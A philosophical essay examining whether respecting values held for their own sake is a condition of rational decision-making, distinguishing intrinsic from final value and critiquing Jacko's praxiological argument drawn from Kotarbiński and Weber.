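# Respect for Intrinsic Moral Values as a Condition of Rational Decision-Making

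## Valuing as a means, valuing for its own sake, and the senses of "rational"

Moral philosophers and theorists of practical reason disagree about whether a person can make a fully rational decision while disregarding moral values. People hold these values, such as the life of a stranger or the keeping of a promise, for their own sake and not merely because honouring them benefits the person who does so. Almost everyone agrees that a rational person picks suitable means to her ends, which philosophers call instrumental rationality. A more controversial proposal is that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality. If it is, then someone with cruel ends and good judgment about means makes no mistake of reason, and morality seems to lose its authority over rational people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) opens with this worry.

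The question is hard to settle partly because the sentence "respect for moral values is a condition of rationality" can express four different claims:

- The presupposition claim: every rational decision presupposes at least one value that the agent holds for its own sake.
- The coherence claim: a rational decision respects whatever values the agent already holds for their own sake.
- The content claim: a rational agent must hold certain moral values, whatever else she wants.
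- The policy claim: keeping moral constraints is a rational policy because it serves the agent's other ends. (A moral constraint is a limit on what an agent may do in pursuit of her goals, including good goals.)

Suppose a factory manager is deciding whether to pour solvent into a river at night. If the presupposition claim is true, she must care about something for its own sake, but this could be her own comfort. The coherence claim gives grounds for criticizing her only if she already cares about the families downstream, while the content claim does so even if she has never cared about them. If the policy claim is true, she should decide against it because people who pollute rivers tend to get caught and lose customers.

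So even a good argument for the presupposition claim does not yet help the families. The policy claim differs from the others because it treats the moral rule as a tool, and it could be true even if nobody held any moral value for its own sake. It is easy to prove one of the modest claims and then assert the content claim as if it followed, so much of the work is in keeping the claims distinct.

### Where the questions stop

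Instrumental value is the value something has because it helps bring about something else, and final value is the value something has for its own sake. Much of the literature calls final value "intrinsic", and some authors call it "autotelic". The sociologist Max Weber distinguished two types of rational action in roughly the same way.

The usual way to bring out the difference is to keep asking what a thing is good for. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) starts with helping people in need. What is good about that? Their needs get met. What is good about that? Perhaps it brings them pleasure. Ask once more, and most people will answer that it just is good for people to be pleased. They aren't being lazy. If one thing gets its goodness from a second, and the second from a third, then somewhere there must be a thing that did not get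 its goodness from elsewhere, or there would be none to pass along. Aristotle starts the *Nicomachean Ethics*, at 1094a, with ends of various activities: medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a ship, military science at victory, household management at wealth. Most of these invite a further question. (Wealth for what?)

The chain shows only where one person's justifications end. Other people's may end elsewhere, and the last item may not deserve to be last, as when a miser's chain ends at money.

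In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore proposed a test for intrinsic value. The test is to imagine a thing existing with nothing else in the universe and ask whether its existence would still be good. A hammer fails because there would be nothing to build. Pleasure presumably passes, and someone who thinks that only pleasure passes is a hedonist. Moore found hedonism incredible because the hedonist has to prefer a world of pure pleasure to one that also contains knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities but has very slightly less pleasure.

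Moore later turned the test into a doctrine in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (Moore 1922), a paper he wrote between 1914 and 1917 and published in a collection. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, report that he held a thing's intrinsic value to depend solely on its intrinsic nature, so that anything exactly like it must have the same value in the same degree. In this narrow sense, intrinsic value depends only on a thing's internal properties and not on its relations to other things.

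The isolation test excludes mere usefulness, as intended, but it also excludes any value that a thing has because of its history, its rarity or its connection with a person. Moore did not see this as a problem, because he equated what is good for its own sake with what is good in virtue of its own nature. Philosophers challenged this view in the 1980s.

### The frying pan, the pen and the dress

Korsgaard (2012) argued in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, that philosophers had treated two distinctions as one. The first is between final goods, which we value for their own sake, and instrumental goods, which we value for the sake of something else. The second is between intrinsic goodness, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic goodness, which comes from some other source. On her account, "intrinsic" and "instrumental" are not opposites, because they belong to different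 distinctions. A thing might therefore have final value and owe that value to its relations, a possibility Moore had ruled out.

Korsgaard's examples are luxurious tools, such as mink coats and gorgeously enamelled frying pans, which people want partly for their own sakes, but "under the condition of their usefulness". Someone who has always dreamed of a mink coat won't swap it for a plastic parka that keeps the cold out better. Yet if human beings never felt cold, nobody would have thought of coats. Shelly Kagan added the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen has long since served its purpose, but Kagan suggests that the world is richer for its existence and would lose something if it were destroyed. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen added a dress that belonged to Princess Diana.

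Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also give the most careful defence of the general claim that some final values are not intrinsic. They don't accept Korsgaard's own argument for it. She locates the source of a thing's value in the interest people take in it, and so outside the thing. But "source" can mean either the features for which we value the thing or whatever makes those features count. A chess move, for example, is legal because of the position on the board, and the position makes it legal because of conventions that players have adopted. In the same way, human desires might confer value on a thing even though everything people value it *for* lies inside the thing. Its value would then still be intrinsic in Moore's sense. So Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen rest their case on the features themselves. People value a wilderness for being untouched by humans and a painting for being the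 original, and both of these features are relations to other things.

One might object that admirers value Diana's dress only as a means of feeling connected to her. One reply is that a wish for connection may explain how they came to care about the dress without being what they care about. We would still value a wilderness that nobody could ever visit, so contact can't be our reason for valuing it.

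A subtler objection suggests that the value belongs to a state of affairs, namely that this dress with this history exists. The history is part of that state of affairs, so Moore's view survives. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that if it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness itself is valuable. They also doubt that people who admire the dress must think it makes the world better, even if those people think nobody should destroy it. Kagan does think the world is better for containing his pen, so the defenders of these examples disagree about what kind of value the examples illustrate.

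Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that the famous cases fail on their defenders' own terms. For the pen, the argument goes like this:

1. If the pen has final value, it has it because of its instrumental value. (Kagan says as much.)
2. The pen has instrumental value because something else has value.
3. "Because of" is transitive. So if the pen has final value, it has it because something else has value.

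But on one standard definition, final value is value that a thing does not derive from the value of anything else, so the pen can't have it. Neither can the mink coat, since Korsgaard calls it essentially instrumental. The dress can't either, because it would have a different value had Diana lived as a villain, so its value must depend on the value of her life. Tucker gets the same result from two other definitions, one based on what it is fitting to care about for its own sake and the other on what contributes directly to the value of the world.

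Tucker thinks the defenders went wrong by inferring that something is an end because it is not merely a means. He offers a third option, sentimental value, which a thing has for particular people because of the feelings it evokes in them. Final value, by contrast, is impartial, he says.

Tucker's argument seriously weakens the pen example, but it does less to undermine the general claim that some final values are not intrinsic. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen need only one case that withstands the argument, and Tucker concedes in a footnote that it may not apply to the forest untouched by human hands, because it isn't clear whose value the forest's value would derive from. His premise that final value is impartial is also contestable. Korsgaard (2025) now argues in *The Natural History of the Good* that everything good must be good for someone, which would leave little room for impartial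 value.

Tucker's more general strategy, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, is to widen the state of affairs until it includes the condition. Suppose that a friendship between Linus and Sally is good only if it makes them happy. If we attribute the value to their happy friendship instead, it no longer depends on anything external. Crediting both the friendship and the happy friendship would count the same good twice. This strategy works well enough for states, but whether it works for a wilderness or a person depends on whether one accepts that states are what people ultimately value, which is the point in dispute.

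Final value is the relevant notion for the question about rationality. Promises and debts of gratitude matter because of a relation between two people. If only the narrow kind of intrinsic value counted, moral values like these would be excluded, or would have to be reformulated in Tucker's manner before anyone could ask whether reason requires respect for them. The four claims concern what agents value for its own sake, wherever its value comes from, so they do not depend on that reformulation.

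### Valuing one thing in more than one way

The frying pan already shows that something can be valued both as a means and for its own sake. Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* adds further distinctions, in friendly corrections to Korsgaard. Korsgaard treats instrumental value as a way in which people value things. Langton argues that it is also a way in which things *have* value, since penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone discovered its powers. She also argues that people can value something neither as a means nor for its own sake. Her character Rudolph values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage, not for its own sake and not, or not only, for its effects. She sees no reason why one thing couldn't have several of these kinds of value at once, or why one person couldn't value it in several of these ways.

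Most people value their health both because it lets them work and for its own sake. People can hold moral values in both ways too. For example, a shopkeeper might give correct change because cheats lose customers and also because she thinks cheating is wrong.

We can test whether she values honesty for its own sake by removing its usefulness and seeing whether she still values it, though the test isn't conclusive. If she starts short-changing tourists who will never come back, she probably valued honesty only as a means. But usefulness can be a condition of valuing something for its own sake. The frying pan's owner may prize it for itself while it cooks, yet lose all interest in it once it no longer can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy even allows that there may be two kinds of instrumental value: one that a means merely reflects from its result, and one that it has in its own right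 because it is a means. This matters for arguments that being moral is in a person's interest. Evidence that honesty benefits someone, and even that she would stop being honest if it didn't, does not prove that she values it only as a means.

### Does anything need to have value for its own sake?

The American pragmatist John Dewey gave a reason to doubt that the chain of questions has to end. The world keeps changing, the solution to one problem causes the next, and what serves as an end in one setting serves as a means in another. So he thought it a mistake to draw up a timeless list of things good for their own sake. In his view, people test value judgments by living by them and seeing whether the results satisfy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, the conditions that warrant such judgments lie in human conduct and not in any fixed point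 outside it. It is unclear how far he meant to go. McDonald, in *Dewey's Theory of Values*, complains of much confusion among commentators, some of whom deny that Dewey has any notion of intrinsic value.

Monroe Beardsley denied that a thing with derived value presupposes another thing with value of its own, and he concluded that all value is extrinsic. One of his examples was a rare stamp, whose value the Post Office could destroy without touching it, by printing a few hundred million more. He also argued that the concept of intrinsic value has no application, because even if something had such value, nobody could know it, and so it could play no part in anyone's reasoning.

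A quick answer to Beardsley is that everything valuable may have *some* extrinsic value and some things may also have intrinsic value. He would say that this misses the point, since he holds that nothing has intrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a better reply. Even if we can't know whether a thing has intrinsic value, it doesn't follow that nothing has it. And if nothing has it but something *could*, there is nothing wrong with the concept. As for the stamp, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that Beardsley presupposes that people can value a thing for its own sake only because of its internal features. That is Moore's view again, and the stamp looks more like a candidate for final value that isn't intrinsic.

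This rescues the concept of final value but doesn't establish that anything has it. Establishing that requires the regress argument. Conee (1980), in *Pleasure and intrinsic goodness*, argues that most familiar sorts of instrumental value do not depend on intrinsic goodness, but that one sort does, and that a version of the First Cause argument can prove it. The sorts might differ because being useful for something requires a result, but not a good one. Arsenic, for example, is useful for poisoning people whether or not there is anything good about poisoning them. But if someone claims that a thing is *good* because of the good it leads to, it is fair to ask where that goodness originates.

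Even so, the regress argument proves less than its users have often wanted. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe that, if it works at all, it proves the existence of final values, not of intrinsic values in the narrow sense. The chain might end in a wilderness or a stamp. Dewey's point about changing contexts also survives in part. It counts against a permanent list of ends, but it's compatible with the claim that each person, whenever she makes a decision, has something she isn't seeking for the sake of anything further. The presupposition claim requires only that she have such an end when she decides, not that she have the same one tomorrow.

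### Valuing and being valuable

There are three further ways to move mistakenly from a modest claim about rationality to an ambitious one. The easiest is to confuse valuing something with its being valuable. Langton gives examples of the two differing in both directions. A miser values money for its own sake, though money has only instrumental value, and a child loves a worthless teddy bear. Conversely, a schemer may treat another person merely as a means, though that person has value of her own.

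Langton's most striking example is Maria von Herbert, a young student of Kant's philosophy who wrote to him in 1791 after a love affair had ended. In a second letter she reported that nothing attracted her any longer, and that "the demands of morality are too easy for me". She did not value happiness or much else. Langton comments that it would still be good for Maria to be happy, and if so, happiness has value for a person who does not value it.

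Tucker accuses Korsgaard, Kagan, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen of treating "valued" and "valuable" as synonyms, and he revives an old argument of Franz Brentano's against doing so. One person loves what another hates. If being loved for its own sake made a thing good, and being hated made it bad, the same thing would be finally good and finally bad. (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen explicitly set out to discuss being valuable, so the charge is a little unfair to them.)

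The presupposition and coherence claims are about what an agent holds valuable, so one can accept both and remain undecided about whether anything is valuable apart from people's attitudes. But someone who defends the content claim by saying that other people's lives really do matter needs that to be true, and also needs a reason to think that a person who fails to notice it has failed *as a reasoner*.

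### Final value and moral value

A thing can have final value without having moral value in any ordinary sense. William Frankena's list of things that philosophers have thought good for their own sake includes knowledge, friendship and just distribution, but also power, adventure and good reputation. A stamp collector who values his stamps for their own sake fully satisfies the presupposition claim, but we can't infer from this how he'll treat his neighbours.

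Philosophers sometimes obscure this by using "moral" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats intrinsic value as a peculiarly moral sort of value, but only in the sense that there is a moral requirement to favour whatever has it. In that sense, even pleasure can be morally good. This broad usage contrasts with prudential value, or what is good for a particular person. Suppose John is a villain. His health is good for him in itself, but one might still deny that it is a good thing that he is healthy, and even call it a bad thing. So a chain of "what is that good for?" questions can stop at a person's own interest, as an egoist's always does, and it takes a separate argument to get from there to morality.

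The reverse also happens. A person can hold to a moral rule and give it no final value, as the policy claim allows.

### Respecting and promoting

Promoting a value means bringing about as much of it as possible, while respecting it means not acting against it oneself. Suppose an editor who cares about truthful reporting learns that if she prints one fabricated story and lets it be publicly exposed, ten other papers will be frightened out of fabricating. She should print it if truthfulness is a value to promote, but not if it is a value to respect, in which case she has to accept more fabrication overall than if she had printed the story.

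Moore thought value should be promoted, and held that the rightness of an action depends entirely on whether its consequences are intrinsically better than those of the alternatives. Marcia Baron, whom Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen quote with approval, denies that all values call for the same response. Some, she says, call for producing as much of them as possible, others for "honoring them by refraining from doing anything that would violate them", and often a mixture is best. Kant's account of persons as ends in themselves is about respecting value rather than promoting it.

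This disagreement underlies the one about frying pans and dresses. If the right response to value is always to promote it, then only states of affairs can have value, because they are what one can bring about. Tucker says that one can aim to listen to Lucy or to learn from her, but that Lucy herself can't be anybody's goal. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that one can cherish, protect or respect things and people themselves. Tucker partly agrees. He allows that if particular things do have ultimate value, the right response to them may be love and respect, while the right response to states is promotion.

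Moral constraints usually express respect, which complicates the coherence claim. Whether the editor's decision to print is coherent with her values depends on *how* she values truthfulness, and she can care about truth for its own sake in more than one way.

### Two senses of "rational"

Like "value", "rational" has more than one sense, and these need to be distinguished. Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's own beliefs, intentions and preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, and does not intend to get on her bike now. Each of these attitudes might be fine alone, but the combination is incoherent, and an observer can see this without knowing anything about the shops, the weather or whether she needs groceries.

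Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons one has, including reasons for choosing ends. A man who stakes his life savings on a horse race may be perfectly coherent, but people call him irrational because there are strong reasons against what he's doing. To make that judgment, one has to know something about his situation and take a view about what counts as a reason.

The difference between structural and substantive rationality is clearest when the end is terrible. Suppose a madman wants a nuclear war and pursues it competently. He obtains the codes, checks his beliefs about the warning systems against good evidence, and launches at the moment most likely to provoke a full reply. He has no conflicting desires and would do it again. He may be rational in the structural sense, but he is irrational in the substantive sense because he has ignored reasons about as strong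 as anyone could have.

Kroon (2022), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, sets out two reasons why rational agents could not be willing to retaliate in a nuclear exchange. These correspond fairly well to the two senses of "rational". The first is that the retaliator cares above all about survival, so she would be choosing prospects that are worse by her own standards. The second is that a genuinely rational agent can't have senseless, destructive revenge among her ends. Only the second reason applies to the madman, who doesn't care about survival, and it requires a conception of rationality that is more than instrumental.

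The madman would be irrational in the structural sense if he didn't take the means to his end, but it doesn't follow that he has reason to take them. In Stephen Darwall's example, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, but doesn't intend to use one. Jo is incoherent. If that gave Jo a strong reason to use the cleaver, people could give themselves reasons for atrocities just by adopting atrocious ends. Darwall avoids this result by arguing that the requirement of coherence rules out Jo's combination of attitudes but implies nothing about what Jo has reason to do, since Jo can also become coherent by giving up the murder.

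Philosophers disagree about how the two senses relate. Some, such as John Broome, use "rational" only for coherence. Others think that coherence and responsiveness to reasons are ultimately the same, or that if a set of attitudes is incoherent, at least one of them must go against the agent's reasons. Critics of that last idea point to cases where reasons permit each attitude separately. The shopper's reasons may permit her to go to the supermarket and also permit her not to ride her bike, but she is still incoherent if she intends to go, knows she can only get there by bike, and doesn't intend to ride it.

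This dispute is partly about a word. Those who reserve "rational" for coherence can agree that the madman had overwhelming reason not to launch, but they wouldn't call his failure irrational. Instrumentalism is a stronger position, which holds that reason assesses the means to an agent's ends but not the ultimate ends themselves. When an instrumentalist calls the madman rational, she means that what he ultimately wants involves no mistake of reason. A defender of the content claim has to show that it does.

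## The argument that efficient choice depends on values held for their own sake

One way to find a mistake in the madman's reasoning would be to start from something instrumentalists already accept, that a rational person chooses efficient means. If nobody can do that without respecting some values for their own sake, then reason bears on ends as well as means. Jacko (2018) takes this approach in *Moral conditions for methodologically rational decisions*. He argues that respect for some moral values is a condition of rational decision-making, and that decisions which fail the condition are either not rational at all or not fully rational.

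Jacko uses "moral values", or "autotelic values", to mean everything that an agent values for its own sake, so even a collector's stamps can count as a moral value.

### Kotarbiński's two kinds of rationality

Jacko takes his notion of rationality from Tadeusz Kotarbiński (1886–1981), the Polish philosopher who founded one of the two main schools of praxiology, the general theory of efficient action. Makowski defines the basic terms in *Praxiology meets Planning Theory of Intention*. An action is effective when it leads to the intended result or helps to bring it about. It is more economic the fewer mental and physical resources it uses to reach its goal. It is efficient when it is the most economic of the effective options.

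Kotarbiński distinguished two ways in which conduct can be rational. It is factually rational to the extent that it fits how things are. It is methodologically rational when a person does what her knowledge recommends, where "knowledge" means information justified well enough to act on as if it were true. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the factory mislabeled the bottle is methodologically rational but factually irrational. If she had grabbed a bottle without reading the label and happened to get the right drug, she would have been factually rational but methodologically irrational.

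Kotarbiński didn't write explicitly about rational *decisions*, so Jacko adapts the idea. He gives three conditions that a methodologically rational decision must meet:

- It is consistent with what the decision maker knows. Someone who ignores a risk she is aware of fails this condition.
- Rational beliefs motivate it. A person's beliefs are rational when she holds them as firmly as their justification warrants, and gives them up when they turn out to be wrong.
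- It aims at effective and efficient action. She may still fail through honest error.

Jacko, who allows that other writers list other conditions, requires that a person's choices cohere with her knowledge and that her beliefs fit her evidence. Neither requirement concerns her ends. Kotarbiński's account of good plans, which Makowski quotes, is similar. It holds that a plan is more rational when its parts have better cognitive justification, and that knowledge of the facts separates a realistic programme from a utopian fancy. By that standard, the madman's plan for a nuclear war might be excellent.

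Values can therefore be a condition of rational decision-making only if respecting one's knowledge or being efficient depends on them, and Jacko tries to argue that both do.

### Respecting what one knows

The argument from truth goes roughly like this:

1. A rational decision is consistent with the agent's knowledge and rests on beliefs that she holds in proportion to their justification.
2. An agent who disregards the truth when she decides violates at least one of these conditions.
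3. So respect for the truth is a prerequisite of rational decisions.
4. So truth is an autotelic value, and in Jacko's sense a moral one, for every rational agent.

Jacko connects this with the old idea of "right reason", which he traces to Socrates, Plato and Aristotle. More surprisingly, he also finds support in the existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre, who thought that people's most basic commitments are arbitrary. As Jacko reads him, Sartre still condemned bad faith, a kind of self-deception in which a person's beliefs are out of proportion to her knowledge, so that she affirms and denies the same thing. A gambler is in bad faith if he knows he is ruined but also tells himself that he's having a slow month. He gives up some of his freedom, because a person has to recognize how things are before he can take a stand against them.

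Sartre exempted basic commitments from this standard, but Kotarbiński applied it to them too. He held that moral norms can be more or less consistent with one another and better or worse grounded in what people know, and that a rational agent prefers the better justified ones. He did not claim that an "ought" follows logically from an "is". Jacko emphasizes that a relativist and an anti-relativist can disagree about all this and still agree that a rational agent respects her own reason.

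Perhaps they can, but that only gets him to step 3. To reach step 4, the agent has to respect truth for its own sake, and he might not. A burglar might study an alarm system with complete intellectual honesty, and drop his favourite theory of the wiring as soon as a test contradicts it. But he would have no interest in the wiring if there were nothing in the house to steal. He is consistent with his knowledge and his beliefs fit his evidence, but he values the truth only as a means to burglary.

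Jacko could reply that the burglar can't use evidence only when it is useful, as he would a crowbar, because he needs evidence to tell when it is useful. This is a good point, and it suggests that making any decision requires some respect for one's own knowledge. But a person can follow a norm throughout an activity without valuing it for its own sake. Speakers have to follow grammar to say anything, for example, but few value it in itself.

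An agent can also use her knowledge to arrange to lose it. A climber with good evidence that climbers who overrate their chances climb better might pay a hypnotist to make her overconfident. Her beliefs on the mountain would then be irrational by Jacko's standard, but her decision to hire the hypnotist would be consistent with everything she knew, rest on justified beliefs, and aim at getting up the mountain as efficiently as possible. Someone who respected truth for its own sake, in the sense of never acting against it, would have refused to hire the hypnotist.

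The English mathematician William Clifford thought it always wrong to believe against the evidence. Engel (2022), in *Kotarbiński on Intellectual Values and Intellectual Ethics*, explains that on this kind of view, wishful thinking is wrong even when it does good, because it goes against the nature of belief. If so, the climber will be believing badly on the mountain, but it doesn't follow that she must value truth for its own sake when she decides.

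Kotarbiński may not support this argument. He preferred the adverb "truly" to the noun "truth", so he would say that Jan thinks truly if he thinks that things are a certain way and they are that way. Engel finds it unclear whether Kotarbiński regarded having true beliefs as a value in its own right. He reads Kotarbiński as locating intellectual values in the skills and habits of people who think well, whether or not those people are conscious of them. This creates a dilemma for Kotarbiński. He believed that only concrete objects exist, so he could not accept values that exist apart from human practices. But if values exist only in those practices, they may be nothing more than ways of doing things well.

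### What counts as a cost

The argument from efficiency is more promising. Jacko bases it on Max Weber's distinction between instrumentally rational and value-rational action. In Jacko's version, an agent making an instrumentally rational decision aims at effectiveness, choosing the means that will work best as far as she knows. In a value-rational decision, she aims at efficiency by respecting her commitment to her autotelic values. Her values form a hierarchy, in which the lower ones matter because they serve the higher ones, and all of them ultimately serve something she values for itself. If she has to sacrifice something, she sacrifices the lower for the higher. Jacko thinks Sartre meant much the same by "authenticity", since an authentic decision expresses the person's fundamental choice of what matters most in her life.

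The argument starts from the third condition, that a rational decision aims at efficiency. Being efficient means getting a job done with as few resources as possible. Jacko says that what counts as a resource, and how much each resource counts, depends on a hierarchy of values, which in turn depends on what the agent values for its own sake. So the agent can't aim at efficiency while ignoring those values, because they define what efficiency is for her.

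In a hypothetical example, a warehouse manager has two plans for the week, and her staff will work some unpaid hours under either.

| | Orders filled | Paid hours | Unpaid hours | Orders per paid hour | Orders per total hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 50 | 30 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Plan B | 90 | 50 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Plan A is more efficient if only paid hours count, and plan B is more efficient if every hour counts. The manager could also count an unpaid hour as some fraction *w* of a paid one. Plan A then yields 100/(50 + 30*w*) orders per weighted hour and plan B yields 90/(50 + 10*w*). The two are equal when *w* is 5/17, or about 0.29, and plan B is more efficient when *w* is higher. The manager can't determine what *w* should be from measurements of the orders and hours, however careful they are.

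Which plan is more efficient also depends on the definition of efficiency. *Effectiveness and Efficiency* (Makowski 2017) quotes Herbert Simon's criterion, which favours the alternative with the largest result for a given use of resources. If the given resource is 50 paid hours, this criterion favours plan A. If the efficient option is instead the effective one that uses the fewest resources, the answer depends on the target. If the manager must fill 100 orders, plan B isn't effective. If she needs only 90, both plans are effective, and plan B uses fewer resources as long as she gives unpaid hours any weight.

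Jacko is right that nobody can rank plans by efficiency without first deciding what matters. In a passage that Makowski quotes, Kotarbiński similarly denied that economy applies only to things people can price. The discovery of the law of gravitation pays for itself in technical improvements, but it also enlightens human minds. A person who acts for the sake of such values may be acting more economically, even though they can't be expressed in money.

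It doesn't follow that what matters must matter for its own sake. The manager might give unpaid hours a high weight only because exhausted staff make mistakes and quit. The weight would then reflect only the effect she expects on her profits. To show that the manager must value something for its own sake, Jacko needs to apply the regress argument again, this time to her reasons for wanting the profits.

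It also doesn't follow that any particular weight is the rational one. A manager who gives unpaid hours no weight still has a definite measure of efficiency, and plan A is better by that measure. She may be callous, but one can call her inefficient only by using somebody else's weights. Jacko cites the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, who held that efficient actions have to promote certain social values and warned that people who calculate efficiency tend to overlook values they can't easily measure. The warning is a good one, but it gives the manager a reason to change her calculation only if she cares about what she left out.

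### The promotion

In Jacko's example, a person accepts a promotion he wants, knowing that it will take him further from goals he ranks higher. Suppose he ranks being at home while his children are small above any job title. His decision seems instrumentally rational because accepting the offer gets him the promotion, but it isn't value-rational.

Jacko argues that efficient choice depends on the values a person holds for their own sake. If someone gains a promotion at the expense of goals he cares about more, his decision is instrumentally rational only with respect to the promotion. It is inefficient overall because he gives up something more important to him for something less important, so it isn't fully rational.

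This seems right, but an instrumentalist can agree with all of it. Instrumentalists allow a person to consider his goals together. This man has several goals and knows how he ranks them, but he is acting against that ranking. He needn't value the higher-ranked goal for its own sake. He would be making the same mistake if he ranked his health above the promotion only because he wanted to keep earning until he was seventy.

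What a person ranks highest also matters. A man who cares about money above everything might be offered the directorship of a famine charity at half his salary, and be tempted by the chance to do some good. By Jacko's reasoning, he ought to turn the job down, because he would be sacrificing a higher value to a lower one according to his own hierarchy.

The father, too, could become coherent either by declining the promotion or by deciding that he had overrated those years at home. Jacko's argument doesn't favour the first over the second, just as coherence alone gives Jo no reason to give up the murder rather than use the cleaver. Favouring the first would require a reason to think that the original ranking was better.

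The example depends on two further assumptions. One is that the father's ranking exists apart from his choices. An economist who infers people's values from their behaviour would say that he must value the promotion more, since he took it. (Jacko refers here to Amartya Sen's criticism of the behavioural foundations of economics.) The other is that ranking one value higher is enough to determine the rational choice. Most parents who put their children above their careers still miss a bedtime now and then for something important at work. They aren't being irrational, because they are comparing a certain amount of time at home with a certain amount of progress at work, and they can't make that comparison just by ranking family above career.

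### Weber's distinction and the limits of weighing

Jacko's use of Weber raises a different problem. In *Economy and Society*, Weber defined value-rational action as action based on the conviction that a certain way of behaving, such as an ethical or religious one, is worthwhile in itself, regardless of its chances of success. He added that the more unconditionally someone devotes himself to such a value, the less he considers consequences, and the more irrational his action looks from the instrumental point of view. Suppose a pacifist refuses to fight in a war whose outcome one more soldier would not change, and would still refuse if the prison sentence were twice as long. He fits Weber's type well, but it would be odd to describe him as aiming at efficiency.

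Weber's other type, instrumentally rational action, suits Jacko's argument better. According to Weber, someone acting this way weighs the end, the means and the secondary results. Lost time with one's children is a secondary result of a promotion, so the father's mistake is a failure of instrumental rationality, and Jacko could have made his point without value-rational action.

Weber's terms are notoriously hard to define, and Jacko admits in a footnote that they are imprecise and open to various interpretations. Kalberg (1980), in *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, surveyed Weber's uses of "rationality", complained that commentators had generally narrowed the theme, and identified four types. A looser reading might suit Jacko better. Weintraub (2005), in *Weber on social action, rationality, & political ethics*, suggests that action is rational to the degree that it involves a conscious,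 continuous and systematic effort to adjust action to explicit ends. He applies this to both of Weber's types, though he says the formulation is not Weber's own. On this reading even the pacifist has an end, which is not to fight, and he can look for the least burdensome way of keeping to it. If he can get a legal exemption, he has no need to go to prison.

But his value now determines which options he will consider at all, and he chooses the most efficient of those that remain. If the warehouse manager thinks that unpaid work is bad, she can count it against a plan, and the worse she thinks it is, the higher she will set *w*. If she instead thinks nobody should have to work without pay, she has no use for *w*, because however high she set it, enough extra orders would make up for the unpaid hours. Both plans include unpaid hours, so she rejects both and looks for another.

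Jacko's definition does not separate promoting a value from respecting it, because he describes value-irrational decisions as those that do not intend to "respect and promote" the agent's values. The thesis in his title concerns respect, but the efficiency argument works best for values that an agent can weigh against others. An agent who treats a value as a limit on her conduct would be incoherent if she crossed that limit, but this incoherence has little to do with using resources efficiently.

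### The consistent miser

A miser who loves money for its own sake would pass Jacko's test. He knows exactly how much he has and never deceives himself about his investments. He refuses every pleasure that would cost him anything, and he gives no money to anyone in his town. Each of his decisions expresses his fundamental choice of what matters most. By Jacko's definition, money is one of his moral values, and he respects it scrupulously.

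Jacko is open about this definition and is entitled to it, but he also uses moral language in its ordinary sense. In his conclusion, he warns that people who leave out the moral aspects of decisions may adopt socially harmful strategies. A miser can consider everything that is moral in the defined sense and still do plenty of social harm. The argument would count against the miser only if it included some value that he doesn't already hold.

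Some of the theories that Jacko discusses do include such a value. He mentions Kant's view that a rational agent respects freedom in herself and in others, Aristotle's view that the highest good is a happiness that fulfils human nature, and the utilitarian concern with useful consequences. Any of these might be grounds for condemning the miser. But Jacko himself says that the Aristotelian and utilitarian versions rest on additional assumptions, for example about human nature. Their case against the miser has to depend on those assumptions, because efficiency alone gives the miser no reason to care about anyone's happiness or needs.

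Engel raises the same difficulty about praxiology in general. If success in action is the main criterion, one can criticize a person for adapting means badly to ends but not for the ends themselves. His example is the two valets of Doctor Mabuse, the criminal in Fritz Lang's film, who can be efficient in a nasty cause. Engel thinks that Kotarbiński avoids the difficulty because he had in mind all the values of good work together, and because he admired the "reliable guardian", someone both competent and trustworthy. That may be true of Kotarbiński, but it's less clear that one can derive trustworthiness from efficiency, since, as Engel himself says, a competent person can be ethically nasty.

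Bukała and Gasparski (2022), in *The Polish School of Praxiology*, report that Kotarbiński's school later came to require "ethicality" of actions as well as effectiveness and efficiency. They acknowledge that Kotarbiński never explicitly said this, though Gasparski defended it as the correct interpretation of him. If efficient actions were already ethical, the extra requirement would be unnecessary. Kotarbiński also divided practical philosophy into separate studies of the happy life, of practical action, and of "how one should live to deserve to be called a decent person". The economist Ludwig von Mises, who founded the rival Austrian school, excluded values altogether. He held that whether an action is ethical depends on the choice of goals, which lies outside the theory of action.

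### A premise without a proof

Jacko says that Kant, Sartre, Kotarbiński and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas justify the thesis *prima facie*, by analysing the experience of making decisions, and that Aristotle, the utilitarians and others add further assumptions. The thesis serves as a premise in these theories and, he writes, "does not have any other proof there." He leaves it open to further investigation.

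Jacko hopes that the agreement of such different thinkers will count in favour of the presupposition claim, but they agree on little of substance. They disagree about what is most valuable, with answers including freedom, happiness, usefulness and a freely chosen project, and share only the belief that a rational agent values *something* for its own sake. This makes the claim look fairly safe, but the main support for it is still the regress argument. Jacko adds only that even a simple comparison of costs requires the agent to have decided what matters.

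Jacko also concedes that game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose, can find good solutions to some dilemmas without considering moral conditions at all, and that his premise may be irrelevant to some research. This doesn't refute the presupposition claim, because a game theorist starts with numbers that represent how much each player wants each outcome, and so takes the players' values as given. But the mathematics is the same whether a player wants an outcome for its own sake or as a means to something else, and whether she wants it out of kindness or spite.

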